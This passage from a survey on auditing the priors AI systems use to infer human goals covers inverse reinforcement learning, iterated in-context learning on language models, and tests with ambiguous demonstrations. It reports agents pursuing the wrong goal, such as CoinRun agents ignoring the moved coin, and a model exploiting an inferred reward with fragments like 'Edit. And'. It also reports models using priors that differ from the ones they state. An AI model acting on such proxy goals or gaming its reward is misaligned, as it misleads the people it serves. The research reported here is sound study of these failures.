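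Lazzati and Metelli also found a bias under Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Under the optimality model, the bias disappears on average if the environment is drawn at random, with all possible dynamics equally likely, but it can remain for a system that works in one particular building.

The uniform prior limits the reward for each action. Lazzati and Metelli's replacement priors instead limit the total discounted reward available from each state and how much a person can lose by taking a worse action there. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with suitable limits, all deterministic policies get equal weight under the optimality model. They prove the same under the other two models for all policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability. Under the optimality model, such a prior would predict 50% in the corridor.

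A prior that treats all policies equally can lead a machine to act as if a person cared about their movements and not about where those movements led. Lazzati and Metelli choose what a machine should do by averaging the reward functions that fit the person's demonstrations. Under the optimality model, and after rescaling, the average gives 1 for whatever the person did in each state they visited and 0 for every other action available there. This is the reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that makes a machine copy the person. Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a 10-by-10 grid in which the arrow actions moved the machine in the opposite direction from before. The machine still tended to repeat the person's actions.

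The new priors also depend on the environment, and Lazzati and Metelli show that a prior built for one environment can be biased in another. In the corridor, for example, a prior that predicts 50% has to give the left-hand room a probability of 1/2 of being the best and each of the other three 1/6. If a builder moves one of those three rooms to the left side, the same prior predicts that 67% of people turn left, while recounting the policies for the new layout gives 50% again. Moving a room does not change what people want, so a prior that has to change with the building is hard to read as a description of what they want.

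Lazzati and Metelli use the prior as a mathematical device for choosing among reward functions when no other information is available, and do not assume that people's rewards follow it. Their method is limited to environments small enough to list every state and action in a table.

### How much is listening worth?

An audit needs to simulate the machine as well as the person, because a prior can have no effect on the simulated person and still determine what the machine does. This happened in an experiment in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024). An imitation gap arises when the demonstrator knows something that the learner does not.

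The learner faces two doors. One has gold behind it, worth 10, and the other has a tiger, worth −100. Before opening a door, the learner can listen for a hint about where the tiger is, which subtracts 1 from its total reward each time. The demonstrator already knew where the tiger was, so it never listened. A learner that copies the demonstrations sees the demonstrator open each door half the time and does the same, which earns −45 on average. If one hint were enough to locate the tiger with certainty, listening once and then opening the correct door would earn 9.

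The demonstrations contain evidence that gold is good and tigers are bad, but none about how unpleasant listening is. As long as listening is at all unpleasant, a simulated demonstrator goes straight to the gold, so a check on its behaviour would pass however unpleasant listening is.

Vuorio and colleagues put a prior on the reward for listening, which they wrote as a multiple k of the best available reward. The learner's policy depends only on the mean of this prior, k*, because the total expected reward is linear in k. A designer who is certain that listening is worth −1 therefore gets the same learner as one who thinks it could be worth anything from −11 to 9.

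The mean had a large effect. As k* approached 1, the learner listened more and found the gold more often. At 1, where listening is worth as much as the gold, it never opened a door. As k* fell, it listened less and took more risks. In a larger grid world with images as input, several values in the middle of the range worked about as well as a hand-written reward, while higher values led to too much listening and lower values to too little. Without the prior, the learner began by picking a door at random.

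Even in the simple version, a wide middle range of values is plausible. With a perfect hint and no discounting, listening is worthwhile as long as its penalty is below 55, so a designer could be wrong about the true penalty by a factor of 50 without causing harm. The designer still needs to know that the mistake is harmless, which requires simulating the machine across a range of values.

Testing the algorithm would not have exposed a bad value in the prior because, as Vuorio and colleagues describe it, the learner behaved optimally for each prior they supplied, including the one under which it listens forever. They also told the learner in advance which states were safe to explore, and left the design of priors for particular problems to the people who work on those problems.

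### How much of the answer still comes from the prior

After the demonstrations arrive, an auditor can measure what they changed. A common measure is posterior contraction:

contraction = 1 − (variance of the posterior ÷ variance of the prior)

A value near 0 means the system has learned almost nothing about a quantity from the data, so its answer still comes from the prior. A value near 1 means the data have greatly narrowed the range of plausible values. The auditor has to measure the right quantity, because the weights on two goals can change a lot while their ratio stays where the prior put it.

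Another approach is to change the prior slightly and see whether the answer changes. Power-scaling does this by raising the prior to a power α:

P(goal | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)^α

An α above 1 strengthens the prior and an α below 1 weakens it. Analysts usually keep α close to 1, but larger changes make the effect easier to see. For the two cups, with the original prior of 0.1 on "blue" and β at 1, the weight on "blue" becomes:

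| Evidence | Weaker prior (α = 0.5) | Original prior (α = 1) | Stronger prior (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person takes the near cup, which is blue | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The person reaches for the far blue cup once | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| The person reaches for it four times | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

The weight the system gives the prior affects its best guess after one informative choice but hardly matters after four. An auditor who saw the middle row would want more evidence before letting the system act.

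Power-scaling has a serious limitation, because a uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform. The test would therefore find no sensitivity to Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, even where that prior strongly favours some policies. Goals with zero prior weight also stay at zero. To find these problems, the auditor has to replace the prior, for example by switching from equal weight on rewards to equal weight on policies.

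### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured contraction on language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. Their demonstrator is a model instead of a person, and they aim to recover the objective it was trained on. They trained it themselves, using a classifier that scores text for toxicity, so they could compare the inferred objective with the real one.

For each prompt, Bou and colleagues collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original model, and treated the trained model's as preferred. They inferred a reward function from these pairs. It is a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule with two options. The prior on the weights is normal with mean zero and the same spread for every feature, which they describe as a belief that no feature matters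 more than any other.

This prior shows why simulation is useful even when a formula is easy to read. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta that represents text with 2,048 numbers. Suppose the reward has one weight for each number, the features all have a variance of 1, and the prior's standard deviation and the rationality parameter are also 1. The difference in reward between two unrelated texts then has a standard deviation of about 64. With the S-shaped curve, the simulated demonstrator would be more than 99% certain of its choice in about 94% of pairs. This is the same problem as with the vague prior about voters, and it gets worse as the number of features grows. A prior standard deviation of about 1/64 would give much less extreme choice probabilities.

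Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next. They measured the spread of the posterior with the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the variances of all the weights. A lower value means a narrower posterior. The spread fell in every round, and they also compared the five-round procedure with a single round:

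| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant (lower is narrower) | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy at picking the preferred text of a pair | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| Uncertainty due to the reward function, on single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Ability to rank toxic and non-toxic texts (0.5 is chance) | 0.795 | 0.832 |

Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, so someone testing only predictions would have judged the two versions about equally good. The total drop of 701 looks large because it is summed over 2,048 weights. The standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%, though Bou and colleagues call the contraction dramatic.

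It is also unclear how much the division into rounds contributed. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the contraction must come from extra data or from the approximation. Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior by treating the weights as independent of one another, which tends to make posteriors too narrow. An exact posterior would stay as wide as the prior in directions where the data provide no evidence.

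Their strongest evidence comes from training the original model again with the average reward function from each round's posterior. With the first round's reward, the model scored well by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but were poor writing. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the real classifier. This test is more informative for an auditor than accuracy on pairs because it shows what happens when a model is trained to pursue the inferred goal.

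The width of the posterior also helped find unreliable cases. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a toxicity classifier scored about 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the inferred reward 0.86 to 0.88. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Part of that correlation follows from the model's form, because when a reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty about the weights produces more variance for texts with extreme features.

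These results don't show how much the prior mattered. A posterior can contract around a wrong answer if the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is too simple for complex behaviour, and that weak features can make different objectives hard to tell apart. They leave other priors, such as one that assumes only a few features matter, to future work. Repeating the analysis with such a prior would be an obvious next test.

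### When nobody can judge the behaviour or draw the goals

The last step of a prior-predictive check needs a standard of comparison, and *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) suggests reference values from knowledge of the subject. These are plentiful for elections but scarce for many of the situations that matter for goals. Nobody knows what share of people would want a household robot to overrule them when they are ill, because hardly anyone has faced the choice. A reviewer who calls a simulated answer plausible is then relying on their own prior, and may well share the designers' mistakes if they have the same background. Even with good reference values, the check is best at catching large errors. In the corridor example, neither 50% nor 75% looks wrong without data on real visitors.

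The result also depends on what the auditor chooses to look at. Half of all simulated trips may turn right because every person chooses at random, or because half of the people always turn right and the rest never do. The difference matters for a robot that serves one person. Graphs can also hide such differences. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that a smoothed density plot can blur sudden steps in the data, and they often prefer a plot that shows the distribution as a hundred dots.

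An auditor cannot detect some wrong assumptions, such as the reversed reward function paired with the reversed planner, from any simulated human behaviour. Simulating the machine's own actions exposes these assumptions only if somebody can recognise the actions as unwanted.

The first step, drawing reward functions from the prior, can also fail. A computer can easily draw them from Ramachandran and Amir's priors, because each is a formula. Meta-learning with MAML produces a single starting point, and for deep networks the Gaussian prior around it is only a rough interpretation. A language model is easier to sample, but it produces behaviour, so the auditor sees P(behaviour) rather than the prior and likelihood that went into it. The wording of the prompt is also evidence about the person, so the auditor never sees the model before any data. To infer the goals behind the behaviour, the auditor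 has to query the model repeatedly and work backwards from its outputs.

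## Recovering a hidden prior by repeated questioning

Psychologists who study people's assumptions also have to infer them from answers. One method, iterated learning, uses each answer to generate the next question. A learner sees some data and guesses which hypothesis produced them. The experimenter simulates new data from that guess, shows them to the learner, and asks for another guess. Under the right conditions, the guesses eventually become random draws from the learner's prior.

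With a language model, the data go into the prompt, so researchers call the method iterated in-context learning. For example, an experimenter may give the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live. If the answer is 80, the experimenter picks a random age between 1 and 80 and asks about a man of that age in the next prompt.

### Why the chain settles on the prior

In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish proved that the method works for a Bayesian learner if it samples hypotheses from its posterior, instead of always choosing the most probable one, and if its likelihood function matches the process that generates the data.

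Suppose the current guess, h, is already a random draw from the prior. The experimenter generates data d from h, and the learner draws a new guess, h′, from its posterior. The probability of each new guess is

the sum, over all h and d, of P(h′ | d) × P(d | h) × P(h) = the sum, over all d, of P(h′ | d) × P(d) = P(h′)

The new guess therefore also follows the prior. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the prior is the only distribution that stays the same from one guess to the next, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

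In the two-cup example, suppose the learner gives "blue" a prior weight of 0.1 and sees one choice per round between a near plain cup and a far blue one, with β set to 1. If every chain starts at "blue", 40% are at "blue" after one round, 20% after two, 13% after three and 11% after four.

Small changes to the set-up can prevent the chain from recovering the prior. If each round showed three choices instead of one, the learner's guess would depend more on its previous guess, and 42% of chains would still be at "blue" after four rounds. More rounds would fix that, but not a mismatched likelihood. If the learner assumes a β of 1, the chain settles on 4% for "blue" when the experimenter simulates people with a β of 2, and on 17% when the simulated people have a β of one half. A learner that always named the most likely goal would answer "near" after either choice, so a prior of 0.9 would look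 like certainty.

### What the chains recovered from GPT-4

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) seems to be the first paper to use this method to recover a language model's priors. Slightly earlier work used related chains. A 2022 study ran them on BERT, an early language model, and *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) found that sampling chains were more efficient than asking a model directly.

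Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on OpenAI's GPT-4 for each of several quantities, including men's lifespans, film takings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. By their statistical test, the lifespan chains settled after 2 rounds and the film chains after 11, which left little time to confirm that the film chains had settled.

The results looked like the priors that psychologists had recovered from people with the same method. Zhu and Griffiths had access only to published graphs of the human data, so they compared the two by eye. The most common values matched for all six everyday quantities, though the shapes of the distributions sometimes differed. For example, people overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, while GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

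A recovered prior should also predict what the model does with new data. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on questions about whether a protein turns a gene on or off. They put three different priors into a Bayesian model and compared its predictions with GPT-4's answers:

| Type of cause | Measure | Uniform prior | Prior favouring few, strong causes | Recovered prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the gene on | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
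| Turns the gene on | Error (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Turns the gene off | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Turns the gene off | Error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. The table supports this only weakly, because the recovered prior barely improves on a uniform one in three of the four rows, and in the last of these it does slightly worse.

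### Chains that settle on a false prior

Zhu and Griffiths recovered a strange prior about coins from GPT-4. They gave it the results of ten coin flips, asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, used its answer to simulate ten new flips, and repeated the process. The chains drifted towards coins that almost always land heads or almost always land tails, as human chains also do.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and just repeats the proportion it sees, answering 70 when the prompt reports 7 heads in 10. The next ten flips, simulated at that rate, might give 8 heads, and the model then answers 80. Once all ten flips come up heads, the model answers 100, and every later flip is also heads. The same happens with tails. Every chain eventually reaches all heads or all tails, and the share that ends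 at all heads equals the proportion of heads at the start. The match with human chains doesn't rule out this explanation, because people who repeated the observed proportion would produce the same pattern.

This explanation can be tested by changing where a chain starts. The starting point eventually stops affecting the chain if the model samples from a posterior, but not if it repeats proportions. Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads for six models. GPT-4o-mini's chains ended where the no-prior explanation predicts. The chains for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half from every starting point, and those for Llama-3.1-70B settled towards the low end.

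GPT-4o also reached the same result from every start, but the result was a coin that nearly always lands heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided answering zero, so only the trap at the heads end remained. It therefore passed the test even though, in their view, it does not believe that coins are biased. On life expectancy, all six models gave consistent and sensible distributions. An auditor can reject a recovered prior that fails the test, but needs more evidence to accept one that passes.

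Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, explain why convergence is weak evidence that a model has a coherent prior. They study chains in which a model repeatedly fills in one variable given the others. If every answer always has some chance of appearing, such a chain settles on a single distribution even when no joint distribution could produce all the model's answers. The result is then a compromise between inconsistent answers.

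That compromise can still be informative. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge 64 proposed answers to maths problems together. It was 79% accurate in a single pass in random order and 89% accurate when a chain repeatedly revised each judgement in light of the others. However, the model sampled poorly from simple distributions. When they repeatedly asked it for a random whole number from 0 to 99, its answers were far from uniform. A model with this weakness may also sample goals poorly from its posterior.

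### The closest work to values

No one appears to have published a study that runs such a chain on human goals or values. Much of the later work on iterated learning concerns language. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that artificial languages shaped by language models had less variety than those shaped by people. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated text and found that the grammar became more regular. They cite evidence that learners who don't follow Bayes' rule show similar dynamics, so a chain may reveal an inductive bias even when nothing inside the learner corresponds to a prior.

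*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) is the closest study to one of values, though it is about faces. It asked four recent models to compare pairs of generated images that differed in one feature and choose which looked more "trustworthy", "intelligent" or "criminal". The sampling chain moved to the chosen image and then varied another feature. If the choices follow the two-option Boltzmann rule, the chain visits images in proportion to the exponential of the value the model assigns them.

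Glasses were the feature most associated with intelligence, and smiling with trustworthiness. All four models also favoured faces with less of the feature labelled "East Asian" for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Cherep and colleagues generated the feature labels automatically. They caution that the results describe the image generator and the model together, and they don't know whether the preferences affect the models' decisions elsewhere.

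When the same models rated or compared images from a fixed set, the resulting distributions were flatter. The researchers acknowledge that a sharper distribution isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results across ten separate chains, but many chains for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL had not converged after 2,000 steps, especially on artworks.

### A proposed chain for goals

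The design below is a proposed way to find out what a model assumes people want when they choose a flat. Nobody appears to have tested it.

1. Write a list of possible goals, such as low rent, a short commute, quiet, and room for guests.
2. Describe one person's choice between two flats, and ask the model which goal matters most to that person.
3. In a new conversation, describe a person with that goal and two new flats, and ask the model which flat the person would take.
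4. Take that choice back to step 2 and repeat.

The model makes the simulated choices itself, so the auditor doesn't have to guess its β. The auditor would still need to check that the model's predictions in step 3 are consistent with how it interprets choices in step 2. Showing only one choice per round should keep the chain from getting stuck on one goal, and changing the flats each round gives every pair of goals a chance to favor different flats. With 100 chains from each of the four goals and 12 rounds per chain, the audit would take 9,600 questions.

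A model that reasons at length before answering may name the most likely goal every time. If the developer provides the model's probabilities for each answer, the auditor can sample the goal from those instead. Refusals could also interrupt the chain. Zhu and Griffiths report that language models often avoid predictions on sensitive subjects, so a model might also avoid questions about why a patient refuses treatment. The chain would not reveal goals missing from the list, however long it ran.

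### What a model states and what it uses

Asking a model directly for its prior would take much less work. *AutoElicit* tested whether the prior a model states matches the one it uses, though for medical predictions rather than human goals. To get the stated prior, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo how strongly each feature, such as a blood measurement, should affect a diagnosis, and how uncertain it was about each answer. They repeated the question with 100 versions of the task description and combined the answers.

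To get the prior in use, they gave the model made-up patients, with no worked examples, and told it to predict their outcomes as a linear model would. They then fitted a linear model to the predictions and read off the weight on each feature. The gap between the two priors, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum, was:

| Task | Gap between stated and used prior |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
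| Diabetes progression | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |

The weights GPT-3.5-turbo used in its predictions were often close to zero, as if the model had little information about which features mattered. The weights it stated were more informative, and statistical models that started from them needed data from fewer patients to predict well. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had medical knowledge that it didn't use in its predictions, though they accept that the stated prior may misrepresent that knowledge.

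GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent, but an auditor can't assume so. People are affected by the prior a model applies, which may differ from the one it states. A model's output might state that most patients value independence, yet the model might then interpret a particular patient's refusal of help as confusion.

### Does the updating follow Bayes' rule?

The proof behind iterated learning assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule. Researchers can test this without knowing the prior, because a Bayesian learner's expected belief after the next observation equals its current belief, which is called the martingale property. In the two-cup example, the weight on "blue" starts at 0.10. The next choice will either raise it to 0.45, with probability 0.195, or lower it to 0.015, with probability 0.805, so the expected weight is still 0.10.

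In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. The flips a model generates contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its predicted chance of heads. Most models passed this test over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. Models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

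Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a more temporary failure on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row and read its exact probabilities at each step. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. As Kim and colleagues point out, a steady average is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't prove it. The drift also means that an auditor has to choose which distribution to call the prior, and the settled distribution is the wrong choice if the deployed system acts on its first answer.

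In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affects a model's support for claims, including contested statements from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. A second model rated that support before and after reasoning. The score is the slope that relates the change in support to the initial support, and it should average zero for a Bayesian reasoner. With a slope of 0.1, support that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more than support that starts at 0.2. The researchers found that reasoning commonly moved models further towards their initial view. Random errors in the initial ratings can't explain this, because they would push the slope below zero.

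He and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues that is more relevant to human goals. It found that language models did not update their beliefs about a user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires over several rounds of conversation.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models followed Bayes' rule more closely. GPT-4's poor results on coin flips seem to contradict this, but Falck and colleagues suggest that its instruction tuning may have been responsible. If so, an auditor should test the finished model, because results from its base model may not carry over.

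### When "the model's prior" names something stable

Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' answers to questions about values shift with wording and order, so the prior inferred from those answers can shift too. If a model puts 30% on a goal when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed last, neither figure is the model's single prior. A chain that shuffles the list every round would produce a stable figure, but it would be an average over orderings, and a deployed system may use only one ordering.

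The idea of a model's prior makes most sense for a narrow question in a fixed setting, such as life expectancy, where all six of Cui and Yu's models gave much the same answers from every starting point. For goals, an auditor should also check that the distribution stays about the same when the question is reworded, and that it predicts what the model infers about new people clearly better than a uniform prior does. Zhu and Griffiths' causal priors would barely meet that last requirement, if at all.

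If the distribution changes with the prompt, the auditor can still measure it under the prompts and conversation lengths the deployed system will use, and report the range. A developer who corrects the model's assumptions under one wording would then know to check the others.

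## Tests with ambiguous and altered demonstrations

When a set of examples fits two goals equally well, the prior determines which one the model infers, as it did when the near cup was also blue. A tester can create such ties on purpose. Suppose a scheduling assistant sees that a user accepted eight invitations to short morning meetings and declined eight to long afternoon meetings. The user may prefer mornings or short meetings. The tester then asks the assistant to predict how the user will answer an invitation to a long morning meeting. If the assistant predicts "accept", it has assumed that the user chose by time of day rather than length.

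Researchers call such examples underspecified demonstrations. Unlike iterated learning, the test does not require the system to update by Bayes' rule.

A counterfactual demonstration test changes one feature of a demonstration, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the inferred goal changes. Suppose the tester changes only the user's name, from one common among men to one common among women, and the inferred goal changes from "get promoted" to "get home early". The assistant has then assumed something about men and women that the demonstrated behavior doesn't support.

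### Running the tests

1. Choose two goals that would lead the system to act differently, and a feature that stands for each, such as time of day and length.
2. Write demonstrations in which the two features always point to the same answer, with equal numbers of each answer.
3. Write test cases in which the features disagree, half of them long morning meetings and half short afternoon ones. An assistant that always predicts "accept" then scores 50% for each feature, instead of appearing to prefer one.
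4. Shuffle the demonstrations, vary the wording, and swap the answer labels.
5. Repeat with many sets of demonstrations, and record how often the predictions follow each feature.
6. For the counterfactual version, write pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, and record how often the inferred goal changes. Compare this with how often it changes when only the wording differs.

A rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 independent test cases and about 1.4 points with 1,200. But test cases that share a set of demonstrations are not fully independent, so adding sets of demonstrations can reduce the error more than adding test cases.

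The rate may not show how strong a preference is. A system that always acts on the more probable goal would follow the time of day in every test case, whether its prior odds were 51 to 49 or a million to one. To measure the strength, the tester can add informative demonstrations one at a time until the prediction changes. If each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the other goal by 7.4, as in the two-cup example, and the third changes the prediction, the original odds were between about 55 and 400 to one. This estimate of the prior depends on the 7.4, which is an assumption about the likelihood.

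### What GPT-3 preferred

Much of this procedure comes from *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled texts. In one experiment, the eight texts labelled "1" were positive film reviews and the eight labelled "0" were negative restaurant reviews. GPT-3 then had to label texts whose sentiment matched one label and whose topic matched the other, such as positive restaurant reviews.

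Each experiment used three random sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test cases. Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and corrected for GPT-3's general tendency to favour one label. They tested the base model and a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table gives a selection of their results, as the share of test cases in which the model followed the dataset's standard feature and not the competing one:

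| Standard feature | Competing feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment of a review | Film or restaurant | 56% | 92% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Whether the sentences share words | 31% | 61% |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Length of the passage | 38% | 75% |
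| Toxicity of a comment | Race mentioned | 53% | 51% |

Both models had a strong bias toward sentiment over punctuation. On sentence pairs and questions, the base model usually followed the competing feature, while the instruction-tuned model followed the standard one. This difference is another reason to test the finished model.

The results for toxicity are harder to interpret. A score near 50% could mean that a model gives the two features equal weight, or that it can't detect either. The tester can check which is true by running the same prompts with only one feature varying.

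### When examples fail to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use a particular feature. They added an instruction, replaced "0" and "1" with meaningful words, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that only the intended feature could explain. The results for the instruction-tuned model show how much depends on the feature:

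| Change to the prompt | Follows film or restaurant instead of sentiment | Follows punctuation instead of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Eight informative examples | 99% | 2% |
| Meaningful label words | 99% | 3% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 99% | about 15% |
| Explanation after each example | 74% | 50% |

Eight informative examples almost completely reversed the preference for sentiment over topic, but hardly affected the preference for sentiment over punctuation. If each example had been as informative as a telling choice between the two cups, all eight together would have multiplied the odds on punctuation by nearly nine million. A low prior alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The model may barely have treated punctuation as a possible rule. Si and colleagues suspect that some features are harder for models to recognise, and that prompting works partly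 by pointing a model to a task it already knows.

A user with an unusual goal could face the same problem. The system might keep attributing a more familiar goal to them, even when their choices would make the actual goal clear to another person. Stating the goal may help more than giving further examples, but this depends on the model. On average across all the tasks, instructions raised the instruction-tuned model's use of the competing feature by 24 percentage points but lowered the base model's by 2.

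Informative examples do help in other settings. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with examples that identified a single rule, using the same test questions. On both tasks studied, accuracy was higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

### Altering what a robot sees

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands a person a mug of coffee. If a demonstration moves the mug in a curve around a laptop, the demonstrator may want to protect the laptop, keep the mug near the person, or simply make curved movements.

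The robot represents the scene with 19 numbers, such as the laptop's position. Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge from the user's instruction which numbers mattered. During training, they randomly changed each irrelevant number j in a scene s and penalised any change in the reward:

penalty for j = |reward(s with j changed) − reward(s)|

An auditor can use the same calculation to test what the finished reward function depends on. If moving the laptop changes the reward when the user cares only about the table, the robot has learned the wrong goal. A counterfactual demonstration test would also have to alter the demonstration and run the inference again.

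The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. But part of the prior now comes from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the person's position as irrelevant, training pushes the reward function to ignore that position.

### The same examples, learned in two ways

A developer can put examples in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them, and the model may generalise differently depending on the method. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods on a task with little everyday meaning. Meta's Llama 3 8B had to sort pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a graph, a straight line separates the classes, but a few examples are consistent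 with many different lines.

Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy from the same examples in the same order. But the prompted model was biased towards the diagonal, the line that separates pairs by which number is larger. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60 degrees. Confavreux and colleagues could still detect the bias after 200 examples of each class. The fine-tuned model also did better on some angles than others, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker. A prior measured by prompting may therefore not be the one that matters when a developer fine-tunes on the same data.

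The order of the examples also mattered. When the two labels strictly alternated, the prompted model continued the pattern and gave every new pair the same label, even pairs that the prompt had already shown with the other label. Longer patterns had little or no effect. A tester who always listed an accepted meeting before a declined one could measure the effect of the order instead of an assumption about the user.

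### Cheese, coins and yellow gems

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples about values. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences.

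The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations contributed to the effect. Li and colleagues studied the values a model adopts, not the ones it attributes to a person, but a system inferring someone's values from their choice of cream cheese would face the same ambiguity.

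Similar ambiguity arises when a programmer supplies the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The training reward fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. In a separate maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

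These tests need a baseline, because an agent can reach the right object by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was often pursuing the coin.

### The planet model that did not learn Newton's laws

Comparing two features tells an auditor which one a model is more likely to use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a broader test, which they call an inductive bias probe, to check whether a model generalises as if it had learned a particular theory of the world.

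The tester first has to specify the theory as a set of states. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the position of the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The test then has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
2. Fit a separate copy of the model to each dataset.
3. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs.

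No single prediction has to be correct, because a small dataset leaves many possible answers. What matters is the pattern across datasets. For yes-or-no answers, Vafa and colleagues measure it with two quantities:

respecting state = P(same prediction | two inputs have the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | two inputs have different states)

A model that gives every input the same answer respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing, so the tester needs both measures.

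In their main experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities in Newton's theory. After fine-tuning on these datasets, the model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

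The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses and distances. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

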